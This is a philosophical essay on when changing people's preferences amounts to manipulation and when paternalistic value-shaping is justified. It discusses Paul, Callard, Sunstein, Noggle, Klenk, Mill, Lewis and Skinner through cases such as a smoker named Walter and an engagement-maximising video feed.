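Pettigrew's calculation also assumes that the would-be parent can predict how he will feel. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't do this for some of life's biggest choices, because they involve transformative experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that these experiences teach people what something is like, which they couldn't have learned any other way, and also change their core preferences. Paul's best-known examples are having a child and becoming a vampire. If Paul is right, the man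 deciding whether to adopt can't calculate the figure of 128.

Critics reply that he can know quite a lot, because he may have helped to raise a much younger brother or watched a close friend become a father. Paul answers that someone with enough experience of this kind may already have been through the transformation. This answer protects the theory but makes it less clear how many parents it applies to.

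Paul suggests that people can instead choose a new experience to find out what it is like and who they will become. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes a passage saying that even choices that lead to hardship bring "revelation". This may be a good reason to have a child, but only for a person who wants to find out. The council can't justify closing the town centre by saying that Hana will discover what it is like to hate cars.

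Agnes Callard thinks much of this literature makes becoming someone else look too much like a single leap. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes people who gradually work towards values they don't yet have. A student signs up for a music class because she suspects there is something in classical music that she can't yet hear. She can't give the full reason for taking the class, because she will understand it only if the class succeeds. Callard calls the reason she has now "proleptic", meaning that it anticipates a better one. The student knows that her present grasp of music is poor and wants her later self to correct it.

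Callard therefore gives the later self more authority than Parfit does, with some justification. The student has asked to change, whereas Hana has asked for nothing. The student also does much of the work herself and can drop out if the music still sounds like noise after a year. But aspiring to new values doesn't show that they are good. A recruit to a cult may also sense that the members understand something he doesn't, and work just as hard to understand it.

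### Approval that the change produced

Suppose that the council closes the centre despite Hana's objections, and ten years later she thanks it. How much her thanks prove depends on how likely she would have been to give them if the closure had been a mistake. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence:

odds that the closure was good, given her approval = earlier odds × P(approval | good) / P(approval | bad)

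The calculation would be circular if "good" meant "approved of". Suppose that, before she spoke, the closure was equally likely to be good or bad. If 90% of people would approve of a good closure and 30% would approve of a bad one, her thanks raise the odds that it was good to 3 to 1. But if people get used to almost any town centre, and 90% would approve either way, the odds stay even. For the same reason, approval that an engineer has installed is worthless as evidence that a change was good.

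Most changes aren't like that. Plenty of adults whose parents made them practise the piano still resent it, so the gratitude of others is some evidence that their parents were right. Approval is better evidence when the person remembers the alternative well, could go back to it, and knows people who disagree with her. If Hana has spent two of the ten years in a city full of cars and was glad to come home, her approval counts somewhat in the council's favour.

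The council can't use her future approval in the same way before it acts. If the council has good reason to think she will approve because closure is better for her, it can give her that reason now, and she may agree. If the only reason to expect her approval is that closure will change her, that approval would equally justify any other change that succeeded in winning her approval.

Even if the council is right about what she will come to value, that doesn't settle whether it may act. Pettigrew considers a government that nudges a man into parenthood when he hasn't decided how much his future self should count and would have decided against it if asked. Afterwards, the man endorses his new values on reflection, which is enough for autonomy on some accounts. Pettigrew still thinks the nudge is wrong, because a government shouldn't have the power to shape its citizens' ends.

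## When is changing what someone wants manipulation?

Pettigrew objects to the nudge into parenthood even though the man ends up glad of it. The objection must therefore be to the influence itself, and people usually call influence they object to in this way "manipulation". The word both describes what somebody did and criticises them for it. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, separates the meaning of "manipulation" from its moral status.

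There are good reasons not to define manipulation as wrongful influence. Under that definition, calling social media manipulative would not explain why it is objectionable. In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) take this point from the philosopher Allen Wood. The definition also implies that manipulation is never right, yet an interrogator who plays on a terrorist's emotions to find a bomb before it explodes seems to be manipulating the terrorist and to be right to do so.

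Definitions are easier to compare on fixed cases. One is the cinema from Colburn's discussion of covert influence, and the others come from a list in Sunstein (2025), *Defining Manipulation*:

- The cinema makes its audience want ice cream by showing subliminal pictures of it. (Real subliminal advertising almost certainly doesn't work this well.)
- A father in a remote part of California presses his grown-up daughter to visit. He raised her for all those years, he says, it wasn't always fun, and who knows how long he has left?
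- A letting company draws attention to a flat's monthly rent and away from the electricity, water and repairs, which cost a lot.
- A platform's AI learns which videos each user is most likely to click on and builds a personal feed to keep her watching. Some users seem to become addicted.

Only some of these cases change what anyone wants. Guilt may make staying at home so unpleasant that the daughter goes to California, even though she doesn't want to go any more than before. The tenants want a cheap flat throughout. The ice cream pictures change a preference, and the feed may. So people can manipulate each other without changing a preference, and whether changing a preference counts as manipulation depends on how somebody does it.

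| Manipulation as | Ice cream | Father | Flat | Feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason entirely | Yes | No | No | Doubtful |
| Hidden influence | Yes | Not if he is blatant | Yes | Depends what users know |
| Trickery | Only if the craving is faulty | Only if the guilt is excessive | Yes | Depends on the designer's aims |
| Pressure | No | Yes | No | Mostly no |
| Trickery or pressure | Only if the craving is faulty | Yes | Yes | Depends on the designer's aims |

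### Bypassing reason and hiding the influence

The cinema audience has no chance to think about the ice cream pictures, which suggests defining manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason. Taken literally, this definition covers little beyond subliminal advertising and hypnosis. It doesn't cover the father, because his daughter has to reason for his influence to work. She has to remember what he did for her and conclude that she owes him a visit.

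A looser version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation. It covers the father, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it also covers graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, appeals to put yourself in someone else's place, and dressing up for an interview. A good suit on one day is poor evidence of what an applicant is usually like, but few people would call wearing it manipulative. Defenders could reply that emotions are sometimes rational, so there is nothing wrong with a frightening picture of something dangerous. That is sensible, but they would then have to say which emotional appeals are rational, which is nearly the question they started with.

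Some apparent manipulators use good arguments. Jongepier and Klenk retell an example by the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician who doesn't care about the environment wins votes by arguing soundly for protecting it. They think she is manipulating the voters. That seems debatable, since she gave the voters good reasons for a true conclusion, and it may be fairer to call her a hypocrite.

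Sunstein's definition belongs to this family. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) called an influence manipulative if it did not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. In his 2025 version, an influence is manipulative if it does not "respect" that capacity. The new wording covers the father more easily, because he engages his daughter's capacity to reflect but shows it little respect. It is also vaguer, since people who disagree about whether a guilt trip is acceptable will probably disagree about whether it is respectful. Sunstein wants to define manipulation before judging it, but admits that his definition includes something like an explanation of why manipulation is usually wrong. He doubts that any single definition will cover every case.

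In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) focus on awareness instead of rationality. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Someone who finds out that she was manipulated feels "played". People who argue or threaten do so openly, so their targets can take the influence into account.

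This account works well for the ice cream and flat examples, and it also distinguishes manipulative nudges from other nudges. Nutrition labels aren't manipulative, because they hide nothing and help people think. Putting healthier food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, although Susser and colleagues add that its benefits may justify it.

The father is harder to fit into this definition, because his daughter knows exactly what he is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use such tactics are usually trying to hide them and failing. That may be true of some fathers, but a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't trying to hide anything. The definition may also be too broad. A host who notices that a guest is shy and quietly steers the conversation to the guest's favourite subject so that he'll stay is covertly using a weakness to influence him. Susser and colleagues could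 say that the host isn't exploiting the shyness, but then "exploiting" seems to mean using it wrongly, which makes the definition depend on a moral judgement.

Whether the feed is covert depends on what users would have to know. Jongepier and Klenk ask whether anyone still fails to notice that autoplay and newsfeeds are designed to capture their attention. But a user may know that without knowing that the software has detected that she watches longest when she feels left out. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal documents, according to which Facebook could tell when teenagers felt "defeated" or "useless". Facebook said that it never used this to target advertisements. By Colburn's test, however, the feed isn't covert if the user reads exactly how it works and goes on watching for the same reasons, though she might still have a complaint.

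### Trickery and pressure

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if too much of it goes to something that matters less for the choice. The letting company therefore manipulates its tenants even if every figure it gives is accurate. The father manipulates his daughter if he makes her feel guiltier than she should, but not if she has neglected him for years and ought to feel guilty. This distinction seems right, and the hidden-influence account can't explain it.

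The ice cream example is now a harder case. If the audience can afford ice cream and will enjoy it, wanting some isn't obviously faulty, so the fault seems to lie in how the desire came about.

Noggle also had to decide whose standards count, and he chose the manipulator's own. Lying is similar, since a liar says what he believes is false. But on this view, a cult recruiter who terrifies teenagers with a date for the end of the world isn't manipulating them if he believes in the date. If the standards are objective instead, a teacher who sincerely passes on a mistaken theory starts to look like a manipulator.

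Pressure needn't involve any faulty state of mind. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Carola, whose husband Mark is a horrible cook and threatens to hurt himself if she doesn't eat what he has made. If he means it, her belief is true and her alarm is appropriate. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In a 1986 example by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes it clear to a patient that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms.

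This account easily covers the case of the father but not those of the ice cream and the flat, and most of its defenders claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Even that claim needs some limit, since a friend who says she'll be sad if you miss her wedding is also applying pressure.

One way to repair the two accounts is to join them with an "or". Joel Rudinow did something like this in 1978, when he defined manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers more cases, but it doesn't explain why trickery and pressure are both called manipulation. In a 2025 book, Noggle answers that both work by producing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, while pressure gets a person to act against her better judgement. His account of pressure fits a daughter who decides she can't afford the trip and then books it because she can't face another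 phone call, but not Carola, who may judge correctly that a bad lunch is better than an injured husband.

Others have given up on an exact definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen thinks that an influence is manipulative to the extent that influencing the person resembles operating a machine. Secrecy and exploiting the person's weaknesses add to the resemblance, but neither is essential. Jongepier and Klenk note that if manipulative acts have no feature in common, no single moral reason can count against them all.

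This may not matter much to a designer. The philosopher Anne Barnhill recommends identifying the specific feature of an influence that leads people to call it manipulative, then asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. In the feed, the feature might be the use of loneliness or the difficulty of stopping. People can investigate either without agreeing on what to call it.

### Manipulation for someone's own good

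Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong overall. Marcia Baron holds that there is a presumption against it, but that the presumption doesn't apply in some settings. A footballer who feints to deceive a defender, for example, has nothing to regret. Where the presumption does apply, something more important can outweigh the wrong, as when the interrogator is looking for the bomb. But the interrogator ought to use an honest method if one would work as well.

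The question of what makes manipulation wrong matters most when the manipulator means to help. Suppose a woman has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and her brother exaggerates the dangers to keep her away. Harm clearly makes manipulation worse, but hardly anyone accepts that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, since that would mean the brother did nothing wrong.

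In *Manipulation As Theft*, Sunstein (2022) argues from welfare that a manipulator replaces the choices of a person who probably knows her own life with those of an outsider who lacks critical information. On this argument, a brother who manipulates his sister risks choosing worse than she would, but if he happens to know better, there is little to object to. The argument is weaker still against someone who changes preferences. A person who knows her own tastes has an advantage over a salesman who has to guess them, but much less of one over a designer who can alter them to fit the product.

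An appeal to autonomy accounts for the brother's case better. He interferes with his sister's decision today to protect a decision she made freely last month. If he damages her autonomy briefly but preserves it in the long run, that would explain why he may have been right to interfere and why it would still have been better to persuade her.

The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person needn't reject all manipulation, because courtship often involves a good deal of it. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, likewise argues that manipulation can leave a person fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology reduces anyone's autonomy.

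Buss is right that the choice remains. The tenants of the flat still choose, but they do so without attending to the drawbacks. They have lost some autonomy on any account that requires more than the power to choose. The loss is usually small and local, unlike Sally's when the psychologists replaced all her values.

Claudia Mills objects that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so that a bad reason is as good as a sound one if it moves the target. Massimo Renzo builds a similar idea into a version of Kant's rule against using people merely as means. On his account, the manipulator leaves the target's reasoning intact but uses it for his own ends. The brother therefore still wrongs his sister, even if his goal is her safety, because he imposes that goal on her instead of leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. This seems to me the best explanation of why people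 resent even kindly manipulation when they find out about it.

This view also implies that the cinema wrongs an audience that enjoys its ice cream. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, only when it infringes some independent right, so she would ask which right the cinema has violated. A right to mental integrity is one candidate, but she could fairly ask for a reason to believe in it that doesn't rest on cases like the cinema. Patricia Greenspan suggests instead that wrongful manipulation breaks the terms of a particular relationship. That would explain why a daughter might accept tactics from her father that she wouldn't accept from a landlord, even if both had her interests at heart.

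### Galbraith's demons

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith raised many of the same points about advertising in *The Affluent Society* (1958), where he called it "the manipulation of consumer desire". He imagined a man "assailed by demons" that filled him with a passion sometimes for silk shirts and sometimes for orange squash. Making shirts for such a man looks worthwhile. But if the shirt makers also control the demons, his passion for shirts is a poor reason to make more of them. Galbraith thought producers in rich countries were in much the same position, because they create the wants they then satisfy.

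Friedrich Hayek, another economist, replied in 1961 that the conclusion doesn't follow. Apart from a few needs such as food and shelter, people learn nearly all their wants from the society around them. Nobody would want novels if nobody had ever written one. If wants were unimportant because they are learned, literature and most of the rest of culture would be unimportant too. Hayek also denied that any producer determines what people want, because each competes with many other influences.

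Hayek's first point is correct, and for a similar reason a preference can be a person's own even if it has outside causes. But the point doesn't refute Galbraith, because how people learned a want may matter even if the fact that they learned it doesn't. A novelist, for example, doesn't usually depend on readers failing to notice how the book is influencing them.

Galbraith's demons also raise the same problem about evidence that arose when Hana thanked the council for closing the town centre. High sales don't show that a product was worth making if the campaign would have produced them even if it wasn't. Hayek's second point is factual, and it is less reassuring where a single company selects most of what a person sees.

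The philosopher Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very rarely manipulates people or undermines their autonomy. In his view, advertisers mostly appeal to desires that people already have. A man who buys hair dye probably wanted to look younger before he saw the advertisement. People also tend to accept the desires that advertising does give them.

The point about existing desires is a good one, because it suggests that many advertisements change beliefs about a product, not deeper preferences. Such advertisements can still be manipulative. The Marlboro man associated vitality with a product that causes lung cancer, which is a clear case of manipulation on the trickery account. The point about acceptance is weaker, since an effective enough campaign could also produce acceptance.

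Michael Phillips argued in 1997, with a large body of evidence, that critics vastly overestimate advertising's power. His conclusion fits the older studies of soap and food brands. An ad that fails to trick people can still be an attempt to trick them, but Galbraith would have much less reason to worry if advertising were weak.

Critics also risk attributing any purchase they dislike to manipulation. George Akerlof and Robert Shiller described many sales practices as manipulative in *Phishing for Phools* (2015). Sarah Skwire objected that they showed contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. Whether or not that is fair to the book, a critic who calls a sales practice manipulative ought to be able to identify the trick it uses.

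### Can software manipulate?

Unlike an advertiser, a program can influence people without intending to. Suppose a program tries out thousands of videos, layouts and notifications and keeps whichever ones make people watch for longer. It may end up with a tactic that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen it, such as a notification that makes a lonely teenager think her friends are talking about her.

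If manipulation has to be intentional, as Susser and colleagues hold, the program doesn't manipulate her. Baron gives this view some support when she observes that it would be strange to apologise for manipulating someone by saying you hadn't realised you were doing it. But Baron doesn't require a plan to mislead, only that you want something from a person and are reckless about how you get it.

Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who don't pay her enough attention. Joan doesn't consciously mean to make them feel guilty, though that seems to be what the presents are for.

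Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A persuader chooses a method because it helps the other person see the reasons she has, whereas a manipulator chooses it because it works. The test is whether the influencer would have switched methods if this one hadn't shown the person any reasons. Klenk compares manipulation to what Frankfurt called bullshit, in which a speaker doesn't care whether what he says is true. On this view all four cases count as manipulation, including the feed, which would contain the same videos whether or not they told the user anything worth knowing.

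Much of ordinary life also meets Klenk's definition of manipulation. Parents putting a coat on a toddler rarely choose the method that best shows the child why to wear one. Klenk accepts that they are often manipulating the child, and thinks this becomes less acceptable as children grow up. That is consistent, but it means a feed could be manipulative in Klenk's sense and still be harmless.

Calling software careless is also odd if it can't care about anything. The word more plausibly describes the people who set the program to maximise viewing time without asking how it would do so. If they later learn that it works by keeping lonely teenagers anxious, and leave it running, they can no longer say that nobody chose the tactic.

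Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, focuses on the person being manipulated. Othello's jealousy would be just as much the product of manipulation if Iago were a robot. Klenk therefore proposes that behaviour counts as manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way, whatever caused the injustice. In Othello's case, the injustice is Iago's disregard for what Othello has reason to believe.

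On this proposal, a user can complain about a feed without first proving that it has a mind. But a lot depends on the words "in the right way". An injustice explains why someone buys a stronger lock after a burglary, but nobody has manipulated her into buying it.

Some philosophers say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense than people do. That seems an acceptable compromise, because a user mainly needs to know whether she has good reason to object to the influence and who could have prevented it. She can find out both without deciding whether software has intentions.

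### Manipulation as theft

Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, argues for a moral right against manipulation and a much narrower legal one. A general ban would be vague and might prohibit too much, so Sunstein would begin with the worst practices. He compares these to theft, because a company that hides its terms from customers, or automatically enrols them in a programme that takes their money and time, has taken something from them much as a thief or a liar would.

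The complaint also applies to "sludge", the friction companies add to discourage people from doing things like cancelling a subscription. In *Preventing Theft*, Sunstein (2025) extends it to the time and money people lose on goods they buy but wish did not exist.

The model fits the letting company, because its tenants can add up what the flat has cost them. It also fits the feed if users regret the evenings they spent on it. But victims of theft normally want their property back, and a user who has come to love the videos doesn't think anyone has taken her evenings. If a company is good enough at changing preferences, few people will complain. To protect what people want as well as what they own, a right against manipulation would have to cover how they came to want it, even when they are happy with the result.

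## May a designer reshape people's values for their own good?

A letting company that hides a flat's heating costs wants its tenants' money. Suppose instead that a designer has nothing to gain and only wants people to have better values.

Sunstein defends a mild form of paternalism using the example of a GPS device. The device is supposed to find a better route than the driver would, but she still chooses the destination. He calls this paternalism about means rather than ends. Sugden replies that if GPS devices are paternalistic, so are road atlases, car mechanics and gardeners, and the word stops being useful. Sugden has a point, because the driver asked for directions. Sunstein's example of Edna, a professor, works better. She thinks joining her university's pension plan would be a terrific idea but never gets round to it. When the university starts enrolling everyone automatically, without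 asking first, she is very glad to get something she already wanted.

Ted, another of Sunstein's characters, smokes, wishes he had never started, and can't stop. His government makes tobacco companies print pictures of people with lung cancer and other diseases on cigarette packets. He can't bear to look at them, so he quits, and is glad. We can also imagine another smoker, Walter, who has smoked for thirty years, fully understands the risks, and would rather have his cigarettes than the extra years of life. Walter already has what he wants, so the government can make him quit for his own good only by overriding his wishes or changing them.

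Changing Walter's ends is harder to justify than helping Ted with his means. The government can judge its success with Ted by his own wish. If the pictures upset him and he goes on smoking, they have failed by his standard, and he can complain. With Walter, the government has to be right about how much pleasure is worth giving up for a longer life, which medical knowledge can't settle. If it is wrong, Walter won't correct the mistake, because he will have come to agree with it.

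### The case for shaping values

Skinner thought that refusing to shape people's behaviour was worse than shaping it, because something always controls behaviour, and people who refuse to control it well leave it to other influences. A father who decides not to influence his daughter's opinion of smoking leaves it to her friends and the tobacco companies.

Skinner also argued that the gentle methods favoured by defenders of freedom are themselves forms of control. Socrates compared himself to a midwife and claimed to draw a geometrical proof out of a slave boy who had never been taught geometry. Skinner pointed out that the boy only agreed to each step, and that there is no evidence he could have repeated the proof alone. In Skinner's view, a teacher who only picks the reading is controlling her pupils, and so is a therapist who only suggests a new job. He suspected that people approve of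 these methods because they are weak, and because they spare the teacher blame when the pupil fails. This is his best point, since someone who admits to influencing people can at least be held responsible for it.

The fact that influence is everywhere doesn't make all of it equally acceptable. Skinner agreed, and judged each form of control by its consequences. In a 1971 essay on chomsky.info, the linguist Noam Chomsky raises a political worry about Skinner's programme. Racist anthropologists of the nineteenth century described the Chinese as malleable by nature, which left no objection to a supposedly superior race controlling them. Chomsky thinks Skinner extends the same doctrine to everybody. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from the claim that people are malleable, though it doesn't prove the claim false.

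A less sweeping defence of shaping starts from practices that most people already accept. Kanwal and Tran mention Aristotle's view that moral education should train desires through habit, and note that modern democracies expect institutions to develop fairness, tolerance and self-control. Teachers, for example, teach six-year-olds to share even if the children don't yet want to. Health services likewise consider it legitimate to try to change people's liking for tobacco or drugs, partly because addiction and misinformation helped to produce it.

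These are strong examples, but few of them involve reshaping an adult's values for that adult's own good. Teachers discourage hitting largely for the sake of the other children. Campaigns against smoking mostly inform people or help smokers like Ted. An addict who hates his craving and asks for treatment is also getting help with a goal he already has. Treating someone whose addiction has left him unable to weigh his options is different, but it can restore his ability to decide without dictating what he decides.

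Kanwal and Tran describe such interventions as a response to "distorted preferences", and a designer could easily apply that label to Walter's preferences. His contentment may be partly a symptom of nicotine addiction. But if he spent six months in hospital without cigarettes, lost the craving, and then chose to start again because he missed smoking, it would be hard to blame nicotine for that choice.

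Now suppose the health service has short films that turn most contented smokers against cigarettes. Nothing in them is false. They work by repeatedly pairing smoking with disgusting images, without giving viewers any new reason to quit. The service is considering showing them to Walter.

### Mill's objection

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. His own good is "not a sufficient warrant". Other people may reason with him, persuade him or beg him, but not compel him. The health service might reply that it isn't compelling Walter, because he will still be free to smoke after the films remove his desire to.

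Mill's chapter on individuality helps to answer this. He complains that people accept that a person's understanding should be his own, but are much less willing to say the same of his desires. Someone whose desires aren't his own has no more character than a steam engine. Mill also thinks that the ability to judge what is worth wanting grows stronger with use, as muscles do. Applied to the films, the objection goes like this:

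1. An adult's own good doesn't justify taking over decisions that mainly concern him.
2. One reason is that he needs to work out for himself what is worth wanting, as well as act on it.
3. Someone who changes his values without going through his judgement takes over that work.
4. So his own good doesn't justify changing his values in this way.

Skinner would reject step 3 because he thought judgement like Walter's is just the product of earlier influences. But Mill never claims that a person's own desires are free of outside influence. He says people develop and modify their desires, and he worries about people who follow custom until they have no tastes of their own. The objection only requires that influences Walter can assess differ from ones that bypass his assessment. This distinction is close to Mele's explanation of what the psychologists did to Sally.

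Mill also argues that it makes sense to let a person choose because his voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least endurable. Once the films have produced Walter's choice, the health service can infer much less from it about what is good for him.

The objection is weaker for a single preference. Mill rests his case on utility, in a broad sense that includes people's development. If the films gave Walter ten more healthy years and left the rest of his mind alone, it isn't obvious that losing one chance to exercise his judgement would outweigh those years. The objection is stronger against giving anyone a general power to change people's preferences. A service allowed to remove a taste for cigarettes because it judges the taste harmful could use the same reasoning against mountaineering or an unhappy vocation. Mill thought the strongest reason for restricting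 what a government does, even where it would do the work well, was the danger of adding to its power.

### Lewis and the Conditioners

The writer C. S. Lewis was more worried about what would guide the designers. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argues that humanity's so-called power over nature is really some people's power over others. Those who own the aeroplanes, for example, decide who may fly. A generation that learned to design people's values would weaken all later generations, because it would already have decided how they would use their machines. A few planners, whom Lewis calls the Conditioners, would hold this power.

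In Lewis's account, earlier teachers passed on moral rules that they believed applied to themselves as well. The Conditioners instead regard conscience as something they manufacture, so they have to decide which kind to make. They can't ask what duty requires, because they are also deciding whether people should go on believing in duty. They can't ask what is good either, because they could produce a dozen ideas of goodness and are trying to pick one. They are left with their own impulses, which Lewis traces to causes such as "heredity, digestion, the weather". Lewis argues that even if the Conditioners aren't wicked, they would have no reason to act on their kind impulses rather than their cruel ones, except that some happen to be stronger.

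The argument does not show that someone who can change a value is unable to rely on it. Suppose a mother could take a pill that would stop her loving her children. Her love would still be an excellent reason not to take it. Similarly, a planner who believes cruelty is wrong can rely on that belief when deciding what to teach, even if he could get rid of it.

Lewis would answer that this planner is still working within traditional morality, and so isn't a Conditioner. That is consistent, but it limits his argument to planners who have abandoned values altogether. Few health ministers have done that, since they, like Walter, think lung cancer is bad.

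Lewis's argument succeeds against a designer whose only standard is that people end up satisfied, since almost any set of values could meet that standard. Skinner at least had another standard, because he ultimately judged practices by whether they helped a culture survive, but a cruel culture can also survive for a very long time.

### Parents and teachers

If Mill's objection applied to every attempt to give people values, it would rule out raising children, which would be a good reason to reject it. The usual reply is that Mill limits his principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties", and that a small child has few settled values to override. Parents also can't wait for a toddler's permission before teaching her to care about other people.

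However, Mill also applied this exception to societies he considered backward, where he thought despotism was legitimate if it aimed at improvement and achieved it. This is dangerous because a ruler who decides when his subjects are ready to govern themselves has an incentive to decide that they aren't. The exception is safer for children because they reach adulthood at a fixed age, whether or not their teachers approve of their opinions.

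Immaturity also doesn't justify teaching a child just anything. A good education leaves her able to criticise it later. Skinner discusses a child who is using a knife dangerously. Her parents could take the knife away, let her cut herself, punish her, shame her, or explain that she should never cut towards herself. Skinner may well be right that the explanation works only because of a lot of earlier conditioning, but it also gives her a rule that she can apply to other knives, and to her father when he slices bread carelessly. Punishment may produce the same behaviour without giving her a rule to check it against.

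If a teacher presents honesty as a rule for everyone, a pupil can notice when the teacher lies. C. S. Lewis valued this feature of older moral education. But the tutor in Rousseau's *Emile* secretly shapes what the boy wants. The boy can't object to a plan he doesn't know about, so Rousseau's scheme is a poor model even for children.

Children also usually have several sources of influence. Mill wanted the state to ensure that every child was educated, but he feared that a general state education would make people alike. Where society could provide other schools, he would accept state schools only as "one among many competing experiments". He proposed that public examinations on disputed subjects test whether pupils knew who held an opinion and on what grounds, not whether they agreed with it. Lewis is likewise grateful that real mothers, nurses and children obstinately defeated the plans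 of educational theorists such as John Locke, who, he notes, wanted children to have leaky shoes and no turn for poetry.

Most ordinary upbringings meet these conditions reasonably well, though an upbringing in a closed sect that keeps its children away from everyone else does not. But the conditions don't justify what the health service does, because Walter is an adult with settled values and the films give him nothing he could use to criticise them.

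### When some steering is unavoidable

Defenders of nudges often argue that nobody can present a choice neutrally. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a surgeon has to tell a patient either how many people survive an operation or how many die, and if she gives both figures, one has to come first. Whatever she says may affect his choice, so it may seem that she does nothing wrong by picking the version that leads to the best decision.

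The standard reply uses the example of the crowded subway car, where passengers couldn't avoid bumping into each other, but Jones still wasn't entitled to shove his rival out of the door. Similarly, the surgeon's wording will inevitably have some effect, but she can avoid using it to get the decision she wants. She could give both figures, ask the patient to explain them in his own words, and correct any misunderstanding. Or she could toss a coin to decide which figure to give first.

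When a designer has to pick something, the interests of the people affected are a good reason to pick one option over another. Choosing at random isn't always better. If a cafeteria let chance decide what went at eye level, it would sometimes promote chips to people who were trying to avoid them, for no benefit to anyone.

The health service, though, doesn't have to choose between films for Walter, because it can show him none. His values may still change if his friends give up smoking or his daughter has a baby, but those things happen for other reasons, and nobody is adjusting them until he gives in. Even if the health service can't avoid influencing him a little, it has no right to influence him more strongly than everyday life does.

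Skinner could say that leaving Walter alone merely lets other people control him. That may be bad for Walter if those people are mainly tobacco advertisers. In that case, the service has a good reason to restrict the advertisers or rebut their claims, and it can do either without using their methods.

### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein's test, that a nudge should make people better off by their own judgement, is supposed to stop designers from imposing their own tastes. Nudging Edna toward a pension easily passes because she wanted one all along, and nudging Ted to quit passes because he wanted to quit.

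Sunstein thinks cases like Ted's are common. When he asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, 70% said they did. Sugden replies that the question set a very low bar, and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. He suggests counting people who use tools to restrain themselves, such as a "panic button" that locks online gamblers out of their accounts for a fixed time. According to a news report he cites, a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users had about 3,000 accounts locked this way each week, or roughly one user in 900. The yearly figure could be much higher, but most users evidently didn't use the button.

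The test works poorly when the nudge affects the judgement, as it did when Mary came to prefer whichever health plan was her default. Another of Sunstein's characters, Thomas, is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. He will be content with whatever his doctor recommends, so the doctor can't use the test to decide what to recommend.

Sunstein says the test still rules some things out. In his example, Gretchen enjoys high-calorie lunches until her employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria, and she comes to choose salad and like it. If she had disliked the salad, the nudge would have failed the test. But the better a designer is at changing tastes, the less the test constrains them, and a designer who could make anybody love anything would always pass. Sunstein sees this danger and quotes the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

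Sugden thinks a nudge changes the context of a choice rather than replacing one preference with another, and that the person's preference depended on context all along. Shortly before his operation, Thomas might read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. Because his judgement changes with the context, the doctor can't use it to decide which context Thomas should choose in. If Sugden is right, even Thomas's later approval may be temporary. If the films work this way, Walter might hate cigarettes in the waiting room but want one again at the pub.

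Pettigrew points out that nudgers promised to help people achieve their own goals, but larger changes can alter the goals themselves. Nudging a man into parenthood, for example, gives him new goals and also causes him to approve of them.

One fix would be to count only what people think beforehand. Walter could then reject the films, but Jonathan, a driver in another of Sunstein's examples, could also reject safety warnings. He liked talking on his phone in the car until vivid warnings convinced him that it was dangerous, and now he can't imagine why anyone does it. There was nothing wrong with warning him, even though he didn't want to stop. He would probably have agreed beforehand that he ought to know if his driving might kill someone. So it is more useful to ask people in advance about the method of influence than about the result.

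For hard cases, Sunstein suggests studying people's welfare directly, or finding out what well-informed people choose when they have to choose for themselves. That could help Thomas's doctor, but it helps less with Walter, who has already made a well-informed choice.

### Conditions for changing Walter

A designer might claim that shaping people's values is acceptable if they consent in advance, the method is public, they can reverse the change, other influences compete with the designer's, or someone is accountable for the change. Each condition would permit something different in Walter's case.

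If the service needs consent in advance, it may offer the films to Ted and Walter but show them only to those who accept. Ted signs up and Walter declines. This rule fits Mill's objection best, because each man judges for himself whether to change. *The citizen choice architect* (Reijula and Hertwig, 2020) goes further and recommends that people learn to nudge themselves, so that each person designs the influence on their own choices.

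Consent can still be flawed. Walter might agree in a panic after a bad X-ray, or because the service has offered him a quicker hip operation. Skinner similarly asks whether prisoners are really free when they volunteer for dangerous drug trials in return for shorter sentences. Consent should also be revocable. Mill denies that anyone may sell himself into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that was the reason for respecting his choice. For the same reason, Walter should be able to stop the films halfway through. Similarly, the lock set by a gambler's panic button lasts only for a fixed period.

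A publicity condition can help expose bad methods, but it is less useful for showing that a method is justified. It would let the service play the films in the waiting room, provided that a notice explained what they were for and how they worked. The notice matters because, as Skinner observes, people can't escape or resist an influence they can't see. Walter could read it and then look away or wait outside. But the service could still expose him to the films against his will, and a notice is little use to a patient who can't leave.

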